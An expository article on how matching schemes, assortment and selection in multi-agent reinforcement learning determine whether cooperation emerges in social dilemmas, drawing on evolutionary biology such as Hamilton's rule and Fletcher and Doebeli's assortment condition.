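# Designing training populations so that cooperation emerges in multi-agent reinforcement learning

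## Social dilemmas, training populations and who plays whom

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Because an agent's reward depends on what the others do, the designer of a training run must choose which agents to include and which of them play together. An agent's training population is all the policies it may meet during training, whether they are still learning or frozen. The same learning algorithm can lead to cooperation under one pairing rule and mutual exploitation under another.

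### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment. A player who cooperates pays a cost c, and the other player receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, writes the four payoffs as b − c, −c, b and 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, values that serve for the later examples too, a player earns:

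| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

In either column, defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating, which is the cost c. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0, when each could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Some authors add c to every entry to avoid negative numbers, which leaves the incentives the same.

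Repeating the game changes the incentives, because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. The best-known way of doing so is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates for a hundred rounds earns 200 points, while one who always defects earns 3 points in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat is a form of conditional cooperation, in which a player decides whether to cooperate based on how the partner has behaved.

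*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives the exact condition under which cooperating raises a player's payoff when both players look only at each other's last move. Let r be the partner's probability of cooperating after the player cooperates, minus its probability of cooperating after the player defects. In the long run, each extra act of cooperation lowers the player's payoff by c and raises it by b times r, so cooperating is worthwhile when r exceeds c/b, which here is one third. Tit-for-tat has r = 1. Always cooperating and always defecting both have r = 0, so neither strategy gives a partner a reason to cooperate.

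The many-player version is the public goods game. Each of n players may put c into a common pot, the pot grows by some multiple, and all n share it equally whether they paid in or not. Under the payoff formulas in *Investment preference promotes cooperation in spatial public goods game*, with five players, a contribution of 1 and a multiple of 3, each player nets 2 if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does. But each contribution returns only 0.6 to the player who made it, so a lone free rider among four contributors gets 2.4.

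### Cleanup and Harvest

Cooperation is a single labelled move in these games, but in most real situations it is a long course of behaviour that somebody first has to discover. Many experiments therefore use two grid games that resemble simple video games. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the rules of both. Five agents move around a map for 1,000 steps, each seeing only a window of 15 by 15 squares, and an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. An agent can also fine another, which subtracts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the target's.

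Cleanup is a public goods problem. Apples grow in a field, but more slowly as waste steadily builds up in a separate body of water, and past a certain level of waste none grow at all. Every episode begins just past that level, so at least one agent has to leave the field and clean. Cleaning earns no reward, while the agents who stay behind eat the apples that result.

Harvest is a commons problem in which cooperating means leaving some apples unpicked. The chance that an apple grows back is 0.05 with three or more other apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An agent that picks every apple in a patch gains a few apples at once, but none grow back there for the rest of the episode.

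Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate and others to defect, then comparing what cooperators and defectors earned for each number of cooperators. Ordinary reinforcement learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game. The groups that did well in Cleanup consisted of agents whose reward fell whenever they earned more than the others, and in those groups two of the five agents did most of the cleaning.

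### Why independent learners usually end in defection

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an agent's observations into a probability for each possible action. The reward is the number the environment returns after each step. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy-gradient update, in which the learner shifts its policy's parameters in the direction that raises its long-term reward. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. The agent plays, the algorithm adds up the reward that followed each action, and actions followed by more reward become more probable. Independent learners each do this for their own reward and treat the other agents as part of the environment.

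Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out what such updates do in the prisoner's dilemma. In their model a policy is a single number x, the probability of cooperating. Under random matching, an agent's choice in this round has no influence on whom it meets next or on how that partner will act. Whatever benefit it can expect from others is therefore the same after either choice and drops out of the comparison, and only the cost remains. For an episode of two rounds, x changes at the rate

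−4αc x²(1 − x)²,

where α is the learning rate. For any x between 0 and 1 the expression is negative, so x always falls. The benefit b does not appear in it at all: if cooperation were worth 300 to the recipient instead of 3, x would fall just as fast. Russell and colleagues prove that the whole population converges to pure defection. It does so even when each agent keeps the same partner throughout, since a policy that consists of one number cannot respond to anything the partner has done.

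Giving agents a memory removes that limitation but often does not change the outcome. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, note that agents need some memory to sustain cooperation, but that permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when they have it. The threshold of one third may explain why learners so often end up defecting. Randomly initialized policies reciprocate little on average, so defection initially earns more reward than cooperation, and every learner drifts toward it before reciprocity can develop. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, observed this collapse in agents that could see the full history of a hundred-round game and trained only against other learners.

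Large language models come to such games with cooperative habits from earlier training, but those habits don't guarantee cooperation after further training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with standard multi-agent reinforcement learning on three social dilemmas, one of which let the players negotiate in plain language. In all three, average reward settled at the level that greedy play produces.

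The choice of partners is one of several influences on whether cooperation emerges, though it is one the designer controls directly. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each playing the repeated game against the whole population. When all of them had a learning rate of 0.2, they converged to permanent defection. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, they converged to a forgiving version of tit-for-tat and earned nearly as much as a group can, even though who played whom had not changed. Early on, all the learners stopped forgiving defections, but the slow learners' reciprocity stayed high, and the population recovered from there.

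### Self-play, population-based training and league training

Self-play trains a policy against current or past copies of itself. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) write that its best-known successes are in Go, chess, poker and video games. Piche and colleagues used a common mixture, in which the opponent is sometimes the current model and sometimes a stored earlier version.

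Population-based training runs many agents at once and periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. In the original method, from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), a weak agent can copy the best performer's weights and then randomly perturb training settings such as the learning rate. The term is also used more loosely. For example, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it for any training against a population of different policies, with or without copying.

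In league training, agents play against a growing pool of past and specialised opponents, and a rule picks the opponent for each game based on earlier results. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) introduced the method for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Some agents in AlphaStar's league played only to find weaknesses in the others, and the league grew to almost 900 players over 44 days.

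In StarCraft, as in Go and chess, one side wins and the other loses. These games involve no cooperation for the training method to destroy, so its success in them is not evidence of how it would perform in social dilemmas.

### Matching schemes and the designer's choices

The matching scheme is the rule that decides which members of the training population play together. Zhang and colleagues express it as a table in which each policy has a row listing its probabilities of training against every other policy. In the simplest form of self-play, each row has a 1 for the latest version and zeros elsewhere. Fictitious self-play, a variant meant to stop a policy from forgetting how to beat its earlier versions, gives each of those versions equal probability.

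Other schemes match agents by their past behaviour. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) includes a form of population-based training that picks opponents of similar skill. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, compared random matching with matching by cooperativeness. They drew five agents from a population of 50 for each game of Cleanup. To match by cooperativeness, they ranked all agents by how much they had recently cleaned and grouped neighbours in the ranking, so that agents who cleaned played with others who cleaned. This sorting creates assortment, the gap between how much cooperation cooperators receive and how much defectors receive. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009) presents assortment as the most fundamental requirement for altruism to evolve.

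A designer chooses, in order, what the update rewards, who plays whom (matching), what agents can see about their partners, and which partners to keep out of training and use only for testing. The update can reward, for example, an agent's own score or the sum of all players' scores, which Piche and colleagues also tried. What agents can see about their partners can determine whether they cooperate. Weis and colleagues had learners play half their games against other learners and half against simple fixed strategies. Cooperation emerged as long as nothing told an agent which kind of partner it was facing. When agents were told at the start of each game, they went back to defecting. Vinyals and colleagues held out a set of agents that imitated particular human strategies for testing.

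### Cooperation with whom

Held-out partners matter because two agents can have identical training scores but treat new partners very differently. Suppose two agents each earn 2 points a round with every member of their training populations. The first plays tit-for-tat with everyone, so when it meets a person who is willing to cooperate, both earn 2 points a round for as long as they play. This is broad cooperation, which is the aim. The second has learned to defect against anyone without a group marker, a visible label that every member of its training population carries. When it meets the same person, who has no marker, it earns 3 points in the first round and the person gets −1. If the person then defects too, both earn 0 in every later round. This is in-group cooperation, or parochialism, and training scores can't reveal it when every training partner carries the marker.

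An outsider, meaning any partner from beyond the agent's group or training population, can also fare badly with an agent that does not discriminate against outsiders. Suppose five agents come from five separate Cleanup runs, and in each run two other agents always did the cleaning. All five have learned to harvest while someone else cleans. When they are put together, nobody cleans, so no apples grow. They look like five defectors from their scores alone, but they fail because they have no agreed division of labour.

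Lerer and Peysakhovich make the same distinction between cooperation problems and coordination problems. In a coordination problem, all the players would gain from cooperating but still have to agree on how to cooperate and how to split the gains. Du and colleagues likewise separate research on strangers who share a goal from research on strangers whose goals may conflict. The two failures need different fixes. An agent that is unwilling to help outsiders gains from defecting, at least in the short run, and will keep defecting until something in its training makes that unrewarding, whereas an agent that is unable to coordinate needs practice with partners who do things differently. One way to tell the failures apart is to put the agent and the outsider in a game where both receive the same reward. Defection gains nothing there, so if they still do badly, unwillingness is unlikely to be the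 reason.

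## Assortment: the condition cooperation has to meet

An agent can cooperate with outsiders only if cooperation survived its training. Biologists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s: how a gene can spread if it makes its carriers help others to their own detriment. In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli answer it by comparing the average payoffs of carriers and non-carriers across the whole population. The type with the higher average becomes more common. The same comparison decides the outcome of a training run whenever the algorithm replaces low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones.

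### What a player gives itself and what its partners give it

Fletcher and Doebeli use the public goods game with N players. Each contribution adds b to the common pot, so b is the benefit to the whole group, including the contributor. With N = 5, b = 3 and c = 1, this is the five-player game described earlier.

In a group with k cooperators, everyone receives kb/N and the cooperators also pay c. Each player's payoff has two parts:

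| | From the player's own act | From the other players |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | b/N − c | (k − 1)b/N |
| Defector | 0 | kb/N |

In a group of five with two cooperators, each cooperator loses 0.4 from its own act and gains 0.6 from the other cooperator's, for a total of 0.2. Each defector gets 1.2. In any mixed group, each defector gets exactly c more than each cooperator, partly because it has one more cooperator among its partners.

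Across the whole population the result can be different, because cooperators and defectors may end up in different kinds of group. Let e_C be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's N − 1 partners, and e_D the average number among a defector's partners. Cooperators earn more on average if

e_C·b/N + b/N − c > e_D·b/N.

Multiplying by N/b and rearranging gives

e_C − e_D > cN/b − 1.

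The left side is the assortment. In the example, the right side is 5/3 − 1, or about 0.67, so cooperation spreads if cooperators have, on average, over 0.67 more cooperators among their four partners than defectors have among theirs. The total number of cooperators in the population does not appear in the condition.

If a contributor's own share b/N were larger than c, the right side would be negative and cooperation would spread even in random groups. Biologists call this weak altruism. It isn't a social dilemma in the sense used here, because a player would gain by contributing no matter what the others did.

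When behaviour varies from game to game, e_C and e_D count cooperative acts regardless of who performs them or why. Tit-for-tat, for example, creates assortment by returning its partners' cooperation.

### Random, sorted and spread-out groups

The table shows four ways of forming groups of five, with b = 3 and c = 1. Half the population cooperates in every row except the last, where one player in five does.

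| How groups form | e_C | e_D | Difference | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| One-fifth of groups sorted by type, the rest random | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| All groups sorted by type | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Exactly one cooperator in each group | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

In random groups, both types have the same partners on average, so a cooperator does worse by the 0.4 it loses on its own contribution. With full sorting, cooperation wins whenever b is larger than c, but the second row shows that much less sorting can be enough. If a share m of the groups contains only one type and the rest are random, cooperators have on average 4m more cooperating partners than defectors do, which exceeds the required 0.67 once m is above one-sixth.

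Spreading cooperators out across groups is worse for cooperation than grouping at random. Fletcher and Doebeli point out that even weak altruism loses under this arrangement. If b is raised to 10, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 2. With one cooperator in each group of five, the cooperator nets 1 while its four partners net 2 each.

The random row assumes a very large population. In a small one, a cooperator cannot be its own partner, so it has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector does. With 50 agents in random groups of five, e_C − e_D is −4/49, or about −0.08. With only five agents, who always play together, it is −1, and cooperators score lower whatever the values of b and c. If the algorithm ranks those five against each other and copies the best, it will copy defectors. Cooperators can outscore defectors only when there are several groups and some contain more cooperators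 than others.

### Pairs, relatives and Hamilton's rule

For pairs, the condition is simpler. Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, introduced the index of assortativity, which for pairs is the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector meets one. Call it a. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the whole benefit goes to the partner. A cooperator therefore earns b times its chance of meeting a cooperator, minus c, and a defector earns b times its own chance. Subtracting one from the other, cooperators earn more when

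ab > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the index has to exceed one-third. Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold for reciprocity was also c/b, because a reciprocating partner likewise cooperates more with those who cooperate.

The two probabilities that make up the index are linked. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) starts from the fact that every mixed pair contains one player of each type, so the number of cooperators in mixed pairs must equal the number of defectors in them. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator therefore meets a cooperator with probability a + (1 − a)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − a)x. Suppose a is 0.4 and only a tenth of the population cooperates. Cooperators then meet each other 46% of the time and earn 0.38 on average, while defectors meet a cooperator 6% of the time and earn 0.18. Cooperation can therefore spread when it is rare, but only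 if the few cooperators meet each other, which is impossible for a single cooperator in a population of defectors.

Hamilton's rule is the special case in which assortment comes from family ties. The biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in the 1960s that natural selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times b exceeds c. Bergstrom's *Evolution of Social Behavior* (2002) shows the link with full siblings, in a simple model where each child inherits its behaviour from one parent chosen at random. Half the time, two siblings inherit from the same parent and behave alike. Otherwise they inherit from different parents, and their behaviour is independent if the parents did not choose each other by type. A cooperator's sibling therefore cooperates with probability ½ + x/2 and a defector's with probability x/2. The index is ½, which is also the siblings' relatedness. With b = 3 and c =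 1, selection favours helping a full sibling, since 1.5 exceeds 1, but not a half-sibling (relatedness ¼) or a first cousin (⅛).

The group condition can take the same form. Fletcher and Doebeli rewrite it as

[(e_C + 1)/N − e_D/N]·b > c,

where the added 1 is the cooperator itself, which also receives a share of its own contribution. The bracket plays the part of relatedness. It is 1 in fully sorted groups, 0 with one cooperator per group, and 0.2 in random groups of five. It too has to exceed one-third in the example.

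The index also helps predict how agents come to behave under a given matching scheme. Bergstrom describes agents in pairs as acting as if their partner would copy their action with probability a and otherwise act like a random member of the population. Alger and Weibull extend this to the evolution of preferences in a wide range of games. When players can't see each other's preferences, the stable preferences put weight a on the payoff a player would get if its partner acted the same way, and the remaining weight on the player's actual payoff.

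More assortment always helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, even in small populations where chance matters. Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, prove that it improves cooperators' odds of increasing in number, whatever their current share of the population, provided that both types do better with a cooperator as their partner. They also give a game that doesn't meet this condition. Two defectors earn 9 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earns only 8, so assortment can help defectors too.

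The index can change during a run as the share of cooperators changes. In Bergstrom's model, players choose partners by labels that are sometimes wrong. When nearly everyone defects, most players labelled "cooperator" are mislabelled defectors, so a true cooperator gains little from pairing with them. When nearly everyone cooperates, most players labelled "defector" are really cooperators, so true defectors still often meet cooperators. The index is zero at both extremes and positive in between, and the population in his model settles at a stable mix of the two types.

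### Help that never reaches the same gene

Interaction between relatives is one way to get assortment, but Fletcher and Doebeli constructed a thought experiment to show that cooperation can spread without it. In their example, bacteria can release a useful enzyme, but doing so lowers their own fitness. Either of two genes, A and B, can switch on production, and a cell with both dies. The remaining cells have A, B, or neither, and those with neither defect. An experimenter pairs every A cell with a B cell, and every defector with another defector.

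With b = 3 and c = 1, every helper earns 2 and every defector earns 0, so A and B both spread and the defectors die out. No helper has ever helped another of its own type, but all the helpers have partners that help them.

The argument works even if helping is fatal. Suppose each carrier of A or B bursts with probability q, killing itself and releasing an enzyme worth b to its partner. A carrier reproduces only if it survives, and it benefits only if its partner bursts, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)qb. This payoff is at most b/4, but the helping genes still spread if it exceeds what defectors get from each other.

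Fletcher and Doebeli call the example "admittedly very artificial", because nature has no experimenter to arrange the pairs. In a training run, the designer can arrange them. Suppose two networks start from different random weights, train separately and both learn to cooperate. If the designer pairs them with each other and pairs defectors with defectors, each cooperator receives more cooperation than any defector does, even though the two cooperators share no weights. The same reasoning applies to partners with different architectures, as Fletcher and Doebeli apply it to cooperation between species.

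### The case for relatedness

Many biologists think relatedness should be central to explanations of cooperation. *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery of the role of relatedness* (Kay, Keller and Lehmann, 2020) examined the top 100 search results for each of "evolution of cooperation" and "evolution of altruism", 195 papers after removing duplicates. Of these, 119 contained a formal model, and altruism evolved in 89 of them. Forty-six of the 89 credited relatedness, and the other 43 credited something else, such as "network reciprocity" or "social diversity". Of those 43, 17 denied that relatedness played a part and 26 hardly mentioned it.

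Kay and colleagues found that the individuals who interact are related in all 43. Typically, players sit on a grid, play with their neighbours and sometimes impose their strategy on one of them. In biological terms, they explain, the neighbour dies and a clone of the player takes its place, so the player then interacts with its own offspring. They count copied strategies as well as genes, so in their terms an agent that copies another's weights is the other's offspring.

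The survey is good evidence that modellers often build in relatedness without noticing, but weaker evidence that altruism requires it. Kay and colleagues worked out from each model's assumptions whether relatedness would arise, but didn't calculate how much. Finding relatedness in 43 models also doesn't rule out another source of assortment in models outside the sample, including ones nobody has built. Kay and colleagues conclude only that they know of no other "biologically relevant" explanation, which doesn't rule out the case of the bacteria and their experimenter.

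Helpers could find each other without common ancestry through a green beard, a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others who have it. Kay and colleagues discuss this mechanism but doubt that it can drive altruism by itself. A single gene would have to produce the mark, the ability to recognise it and the help. The arrangement is also unstable unless the mark is almost perfectly correlated with helping, because a carrier that keeps the mark but stops helping still receives help. Trained agents with a fixed visible label have the same problem, since learning can change their behaviour but not the label. Where the mark does work, it may produce parochialism.

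Much of the disagreement concerns definitions. Lehmann and Keller (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, call helping altruistic only if it lowers the helper's own lifetime number of offspring. They classify help that a partner later repays as cooperation. Kay and colleagues use the same distinction, so reciprocity couldn't have counted as an exception in their survey. Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness?*, argues that Fletcher and Doebeli have in effect introduced a new concept of altruism, which covers any cooperative behaviour that needs assortment to evolve, including reciprocal help. Rosas defends this concept against its critics, but if he is right that it is new, the two camps are partly using "altruism" to mean different things.

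They also count benefits differently. Inclusive fitness, Hamilton's method, credits a helper with the benefits it gives to relatives, while Fletcher and Doebeli credit each benefit to the agent that receives it. Either method gives the right total as long as no benefit is counted for both the helper and the recipient, and the choice doesn't affect which agents a training algorithm will copy.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Kay and colleagues define relatedness as a measure of assortment and call assortment a necessary condition for altruism. The source of assortment is what matters for training. In nature, the usual source is common descent. In a training population, assortment can come from copied weights, sorting by past behaviour, partner choice or reciprocity. Copied weights stop producing assortment if the copies keep learning and drift apart, so a record of which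 agents were copied from which can't replace a record of how they behave.

Still, Kay and colleagues argue that relatedness is useful in practice. Biologists know how it changes with migration, group size and survival, so they can predict how a change in living conditions will affect altruism. They can't make such predictions from "spatial structure" alone. Similarly, when copying is the main source of assortment in a run, a designer can expect assortment to weaken if copies move between groups more often or the groups get larger.

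### When copies compete with each other

Relatives that live close together help each other, but they also compete for the same places. Kay and colleagues note that this competition can cancel the benefits of altruism entirely. The payoff condition above leaves out this local competition because it assumes that each agent competes with the whole population.

Population-based training can break that assumption. Suppose 50 agents play in ten fully sorted groups of five, so that every cooperator earns 2 and every defector earns 0. If the algorithm ranks all 50 together, it replaces defectors with copies of cooperators. If it ranks each group separately and replaces the worst member with a copy of the best, nothing changes, because everyone in a group has the same score. If one agent in a cooperative group then starts to defect, it earns 2.4 while the other four earn 1.4, and the algorithm copies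 the defector. Defection can spread even though the groups started fully sorted, because cooperators help only the agents they are competing against. For cooperation to spread, agents need to play with similar partners but be ranked against a wider population.

### When the benefit and cost are not constant

So far b and c have been fixed numbers, but in many tasks the value of one agent's help depends on how many others are helping. In Cleanup, one cleaner may not clear enough waste for apples to grow, two may be enough, and a fifth adds little because no agent is left to harvest them.

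Biologists have argued for decades about whether Hamilton's rule still holds in such cases. The usual defence redefines b and c as slopes from a linear regression fitted to data on helping and offspring. Allen explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that this version always agrees with what selection did, but only because it is calculated from the known outcome. It gives no new predictions, and its b and c may explain little about how the behaviour works.

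van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, replaces the single rule with a family of them. The simplest covers traits that affect only their carrier. Hamilton's original rule adds a constant effect on the partner, and the next rule adds an effect that depends on both players' behaviour. All of them get the direction of selection right when applied in this way to any case. But if the chosen rule is too simple for the case, its supposedly constant benefits and costs change whenever the make-up of the population changes.

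An example with pairs shows why the extra term matters. Keep b = 3 and c = 1, but give both players a bonus of 0.5 when both cooperate. Defecting still pays more against either kind of partner. Cooperators now earn more on average if

3a + 0.5 × (the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator) > 1.

If the index is 0.25, which is too low without the bonus, the formula given earlier for that chance shows that the condition holds only when more than a third of the population already cooperates. Cooperation takes over when the starting share is above a third and dies out when it is below. A designer who saw cooperation collapse might blame the matching scheme, even though the same scheme would have worked with more cooperators at the start.

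Whether Hamilton's rule holds also depends on how benefits (b) and costs (c) are measured. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) shows that the rule always holds when b and c are fitted slopes, but can fail when they are counterfactual, meaning the difference an individual would have made by acting otherwise. Both kinds of measurement are possible in a training run.

### Measuring assortment during a run

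Trained policies are usually probabilistic, so an agent that cooperates 60% of the time is neither a cooperator nor a defector. van Veelen gives each individual a score from 0 to 1 and compares it with its partner's score. The same method works for a training log:

1. Over a window of many games, record each agent's average cooperation. In a matrix game, this is how often it cooperates. In Cleanup, it could be the amount of waste removed, scaled so that the most an agent could remove counts as 1.
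2. Record the total cooperation of its partners in each game, leaving out the agent itself, and average that over the same games.
3. Plot the second number against the first, with one point for each agent, and fit a straight line.

The line equals e_D at zero and e_C at one, so its slope is e_C − e_D. If every agent always cooperates or always defects, e_C and e_D are exactly Fletcher and Doebeli's quantities. When agents interact in pairs, the slope is the index of assortativity.

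Comparing how much cooperation cooperative acts and defections meet, instead of fitting the line, can give the wrong answer. Suppose half the agents cooperate 60% of the time, half cooperate 40% of the time, and each plays only with its own kind. The first kind earns 1.2 a round and the second earns 0.8, so the algorithm copies the more cooperative kind. But cooperative acts meet cooperation 52% of the time and defections meet it 48% of the time, a gap of only 0.04, which is far below the threshold of one-third. Most of the variation between acts is chance within a single policy, which the algorithm doesn't copy. The line through the agents' averages has a slope of 1, which gives the right prediction.

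Applying the threshold also requires estimates of b and c, which come from regressing each agent's reward on its own cooperation and its partners' cooperation. In the five-player example, the coefficients would be −0.4 and 0.6, so cooperators earn more when 0.6 times the slope exceeds 0.4. If the coefficients shift as the population changes, constant values of b and c are probably too simple, and the regression should include a term for the agent's own cooperation multiplied by its partners'. Logging how much the agents differ in cooperativeness also helps, because the slope is mostly noise when they barely differ.

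A high slope shows that cooperative agents received more cooperation, but their own cooperation may not have caused it. To check, the designer can replace one agent with a script that always cooperates, then with one that always defects, and compare how the partners respond. Each script has to play long enough for both the partners and the matching scheme to react. Among tit-for-tat players, the defecting script soon receives almost no cooperation. Among copies of an agent that always cooperates, with fixed pairings, the defecting script receives as much cooperation as the cooperating script and earns 3 a round instead of 2. The slope can still be 1 in that case, so an algorithm that copies high scorers favours cooperation, while an agent that learns from its own rewards has an incentive to defect.

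## What the training update rewards in self-play and population-based training

Population-based training and policy gradient can favour opposite behaviour in the same game. This is because population-based training copies the whole policies of high-scoring agents, whereas policy gradient changes the probability of single actions based on the agent's own reward.

### One policy playing its own copy

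Take the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a policy that consists of one number x, its probability of cooperating. If the partner cooperates with probability y, the policy earns on average

by − cx.

In self-play the partner is a copy of the player, so y equals x. But a policy gradient on the player's own reward measures how that reward changes with x while y stays constant. This slope is −c, or −1 when b = 3 and c = 1, so training lowers x.

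Now suppose an algorithm alters x slightly, plays the altered policy against a copy of itself, and keeps the change if the score rises. Both players change together, so the score is (b − c)x and its slope is b − c, or +2. At x = 0.5 each player earns 1. If only one player moves to 0.6, that player earns 0.9, but if both move, each earns 1.2.

The gradient holds the partner constant even when both players run on the same network, because the update strengthens or weakens each action according to the reward of the player who took it. The benefit of a cooperative act goes into the other player's reward, so the update doesn't credit that act for it. Learning from both players' experience adds two slopes of −c, for a total of −2c.

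The index of assortativity, a, is 0 among actions and 1 among policies. It is 0 among actions because two copies of a policy choose independently in a single round, so whether one copy cooperates or defects, its partner cooperates with probability x. It is 1 among policies because every policy plays against its own copy. Substituting these values into ab − c gives −c for the gradient and b − c for selection.

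| What the update follows | Partners | Slope | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on own reward | Own copy | −c | −1 |
| Gradient on own reward | Random, large pool | −c | −1 |
| Selection on the policy's score | Own copy | b − c | +2 |
| Selection on the policy's score | Random, large pool | −c | −1 |
| Gradient on own reward plus a share α of the partner's | Any | αb − c | 3α − 1 |

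In the one-shot game, the matching scheme affects selection but not a gradient on an agent's own reward. It also affects gradient learners once an action can influence later rounds, either because partners reciprocate or because cooperating brings better partners, which Russell and colleagues prove for some partner-selection rules.

The language models that Piche and colleagues trained could see earlier rounds, so they could have learned to reciprocate, but they became greedy instead. In the game with messages, two players divide coins that are worth more to one of them than to the other. The trained agents truthfully told each other what the coins were worth to them, then each claimed all the coins. When Piche and colleagues added stored earlier versions of the agents to the pool of opponents but still trained each agent on its own reward, all the runs still became greedy.

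### Policy gradient and the replicator dynamic

Evolutionary game theorists describe the spread of competing types with an equation called the replicator dynamic. As Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write it, the share of a population that plays an action changes at the rate

share × (payoff of the action − average payoff).

If a share x of the population cooperates and partners meet at random, this rate is −c·x(1 − x). *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) applies the equation to the prisoner's dilemma and shows that the whole population ends up defecting, even if cooperators are added along the way. If each type met only its own kind, the rate would be (b − c)·x(1 − x), and cooperation would take over.

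Policy gradient has almost the same form. A network usually gives each action a number, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the gradient for symmetric games and finds that each logit changes by the action's probability times the difference between its payoff and the average, which is the replicator expression. The derivation varies only the first player's policy and holds the second player's fixed. A single network playing itself therefore shifts in the same direction as a large population of pure cooperators and pure defectors who meet at random.

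The speeds differ, however, because the gradient changes the logits, which the softmax then converts to probabilities. Hennes and colleagues show that this conversion introduces an extra factor of the action's own probability. In the dilemma, the gradient's speed is proportional to x²(1 − x)², while the replicator's is proportional to x(1 − x). As x falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the replicator slows by a factor of about 25 and the gradient by about 640.

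Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A gradient learner that had settled on heads was slow to switch, and much slower when they added a third action that always lost. A learner that followed the replicator dynamic switched quickly. Their remedy is to change one line of the gradient algorithm so that it skips the softmax step.

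In a social dilemma, this change would not make cooperation more rewarding, because the sign of the slope stays the same. The slowness does affect when to introduce a scheme that makes cooperation worthwhile. If agents already cooperate only 1% of the time, the scheme will take a long time to show any effect, and the designer may wrongly conclude that it has failed. It is safer to introduce it while the agents still cooperate fairly often.

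### The population-based training loop

Population-based training combines gradient updates with copying of higher-scoring agents. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* allows the score used to choose which agents to copy to differ from the quantity the gradient increases, although the two should be correlated. The gradient can therefore push towards defection while copying pushes towards cooperation, or the reverse.

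The best-known early example in a multi-agent game is the system that Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, built for capture the flag. In this mode of the video game Quake III Arena, two teams try to carry off each other's flags. Thirty agents trained together in games of two against two. The loop has four steps:

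1. Play. The system picks one agent at random and draws three others without replacement, favouring those that the first agent has an even chance of beating. It splits the four into teams at random. As games go on, each agent's network learns by policy gradient from that agent's own experience. This is where training acts on single actions.
2. Score. Results feed an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance of winning. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings.
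3. Copy. From time to time the system compares two agents by estimating how a team made up only of the first would do against a team made up only of the second. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent takes over the stronger one's weights, reward settings and training settings. This is where selection acts on whole policies.
4. Mutate. Each inherited setting has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent then has to play 1,000 games before its settings can mutate again.

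The copying step is close to the self-play row of the table, because it depends on an estimate of how well a policy does when its teammate is a clone. The system gets this estimate by doubling each agent's rating, without ever playing the clone teams against each other. Doubling assumes that teammates' skills add up, so the estimate would be too high for an agent that works well with others but gets in the way of its own copy.

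The gradient update trains each agent to maximize an internal reward that assigns points to 13 kinds of event. Under the game's default points, an agent gets 6 when it captures the flag and 5 when its teammate does. Jaderberg and colleagues let each agent's points change through copying and mutation, so selection for winning changed what the gradient update rewarded. Early in training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the flag. Later that weight fell, and the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled.

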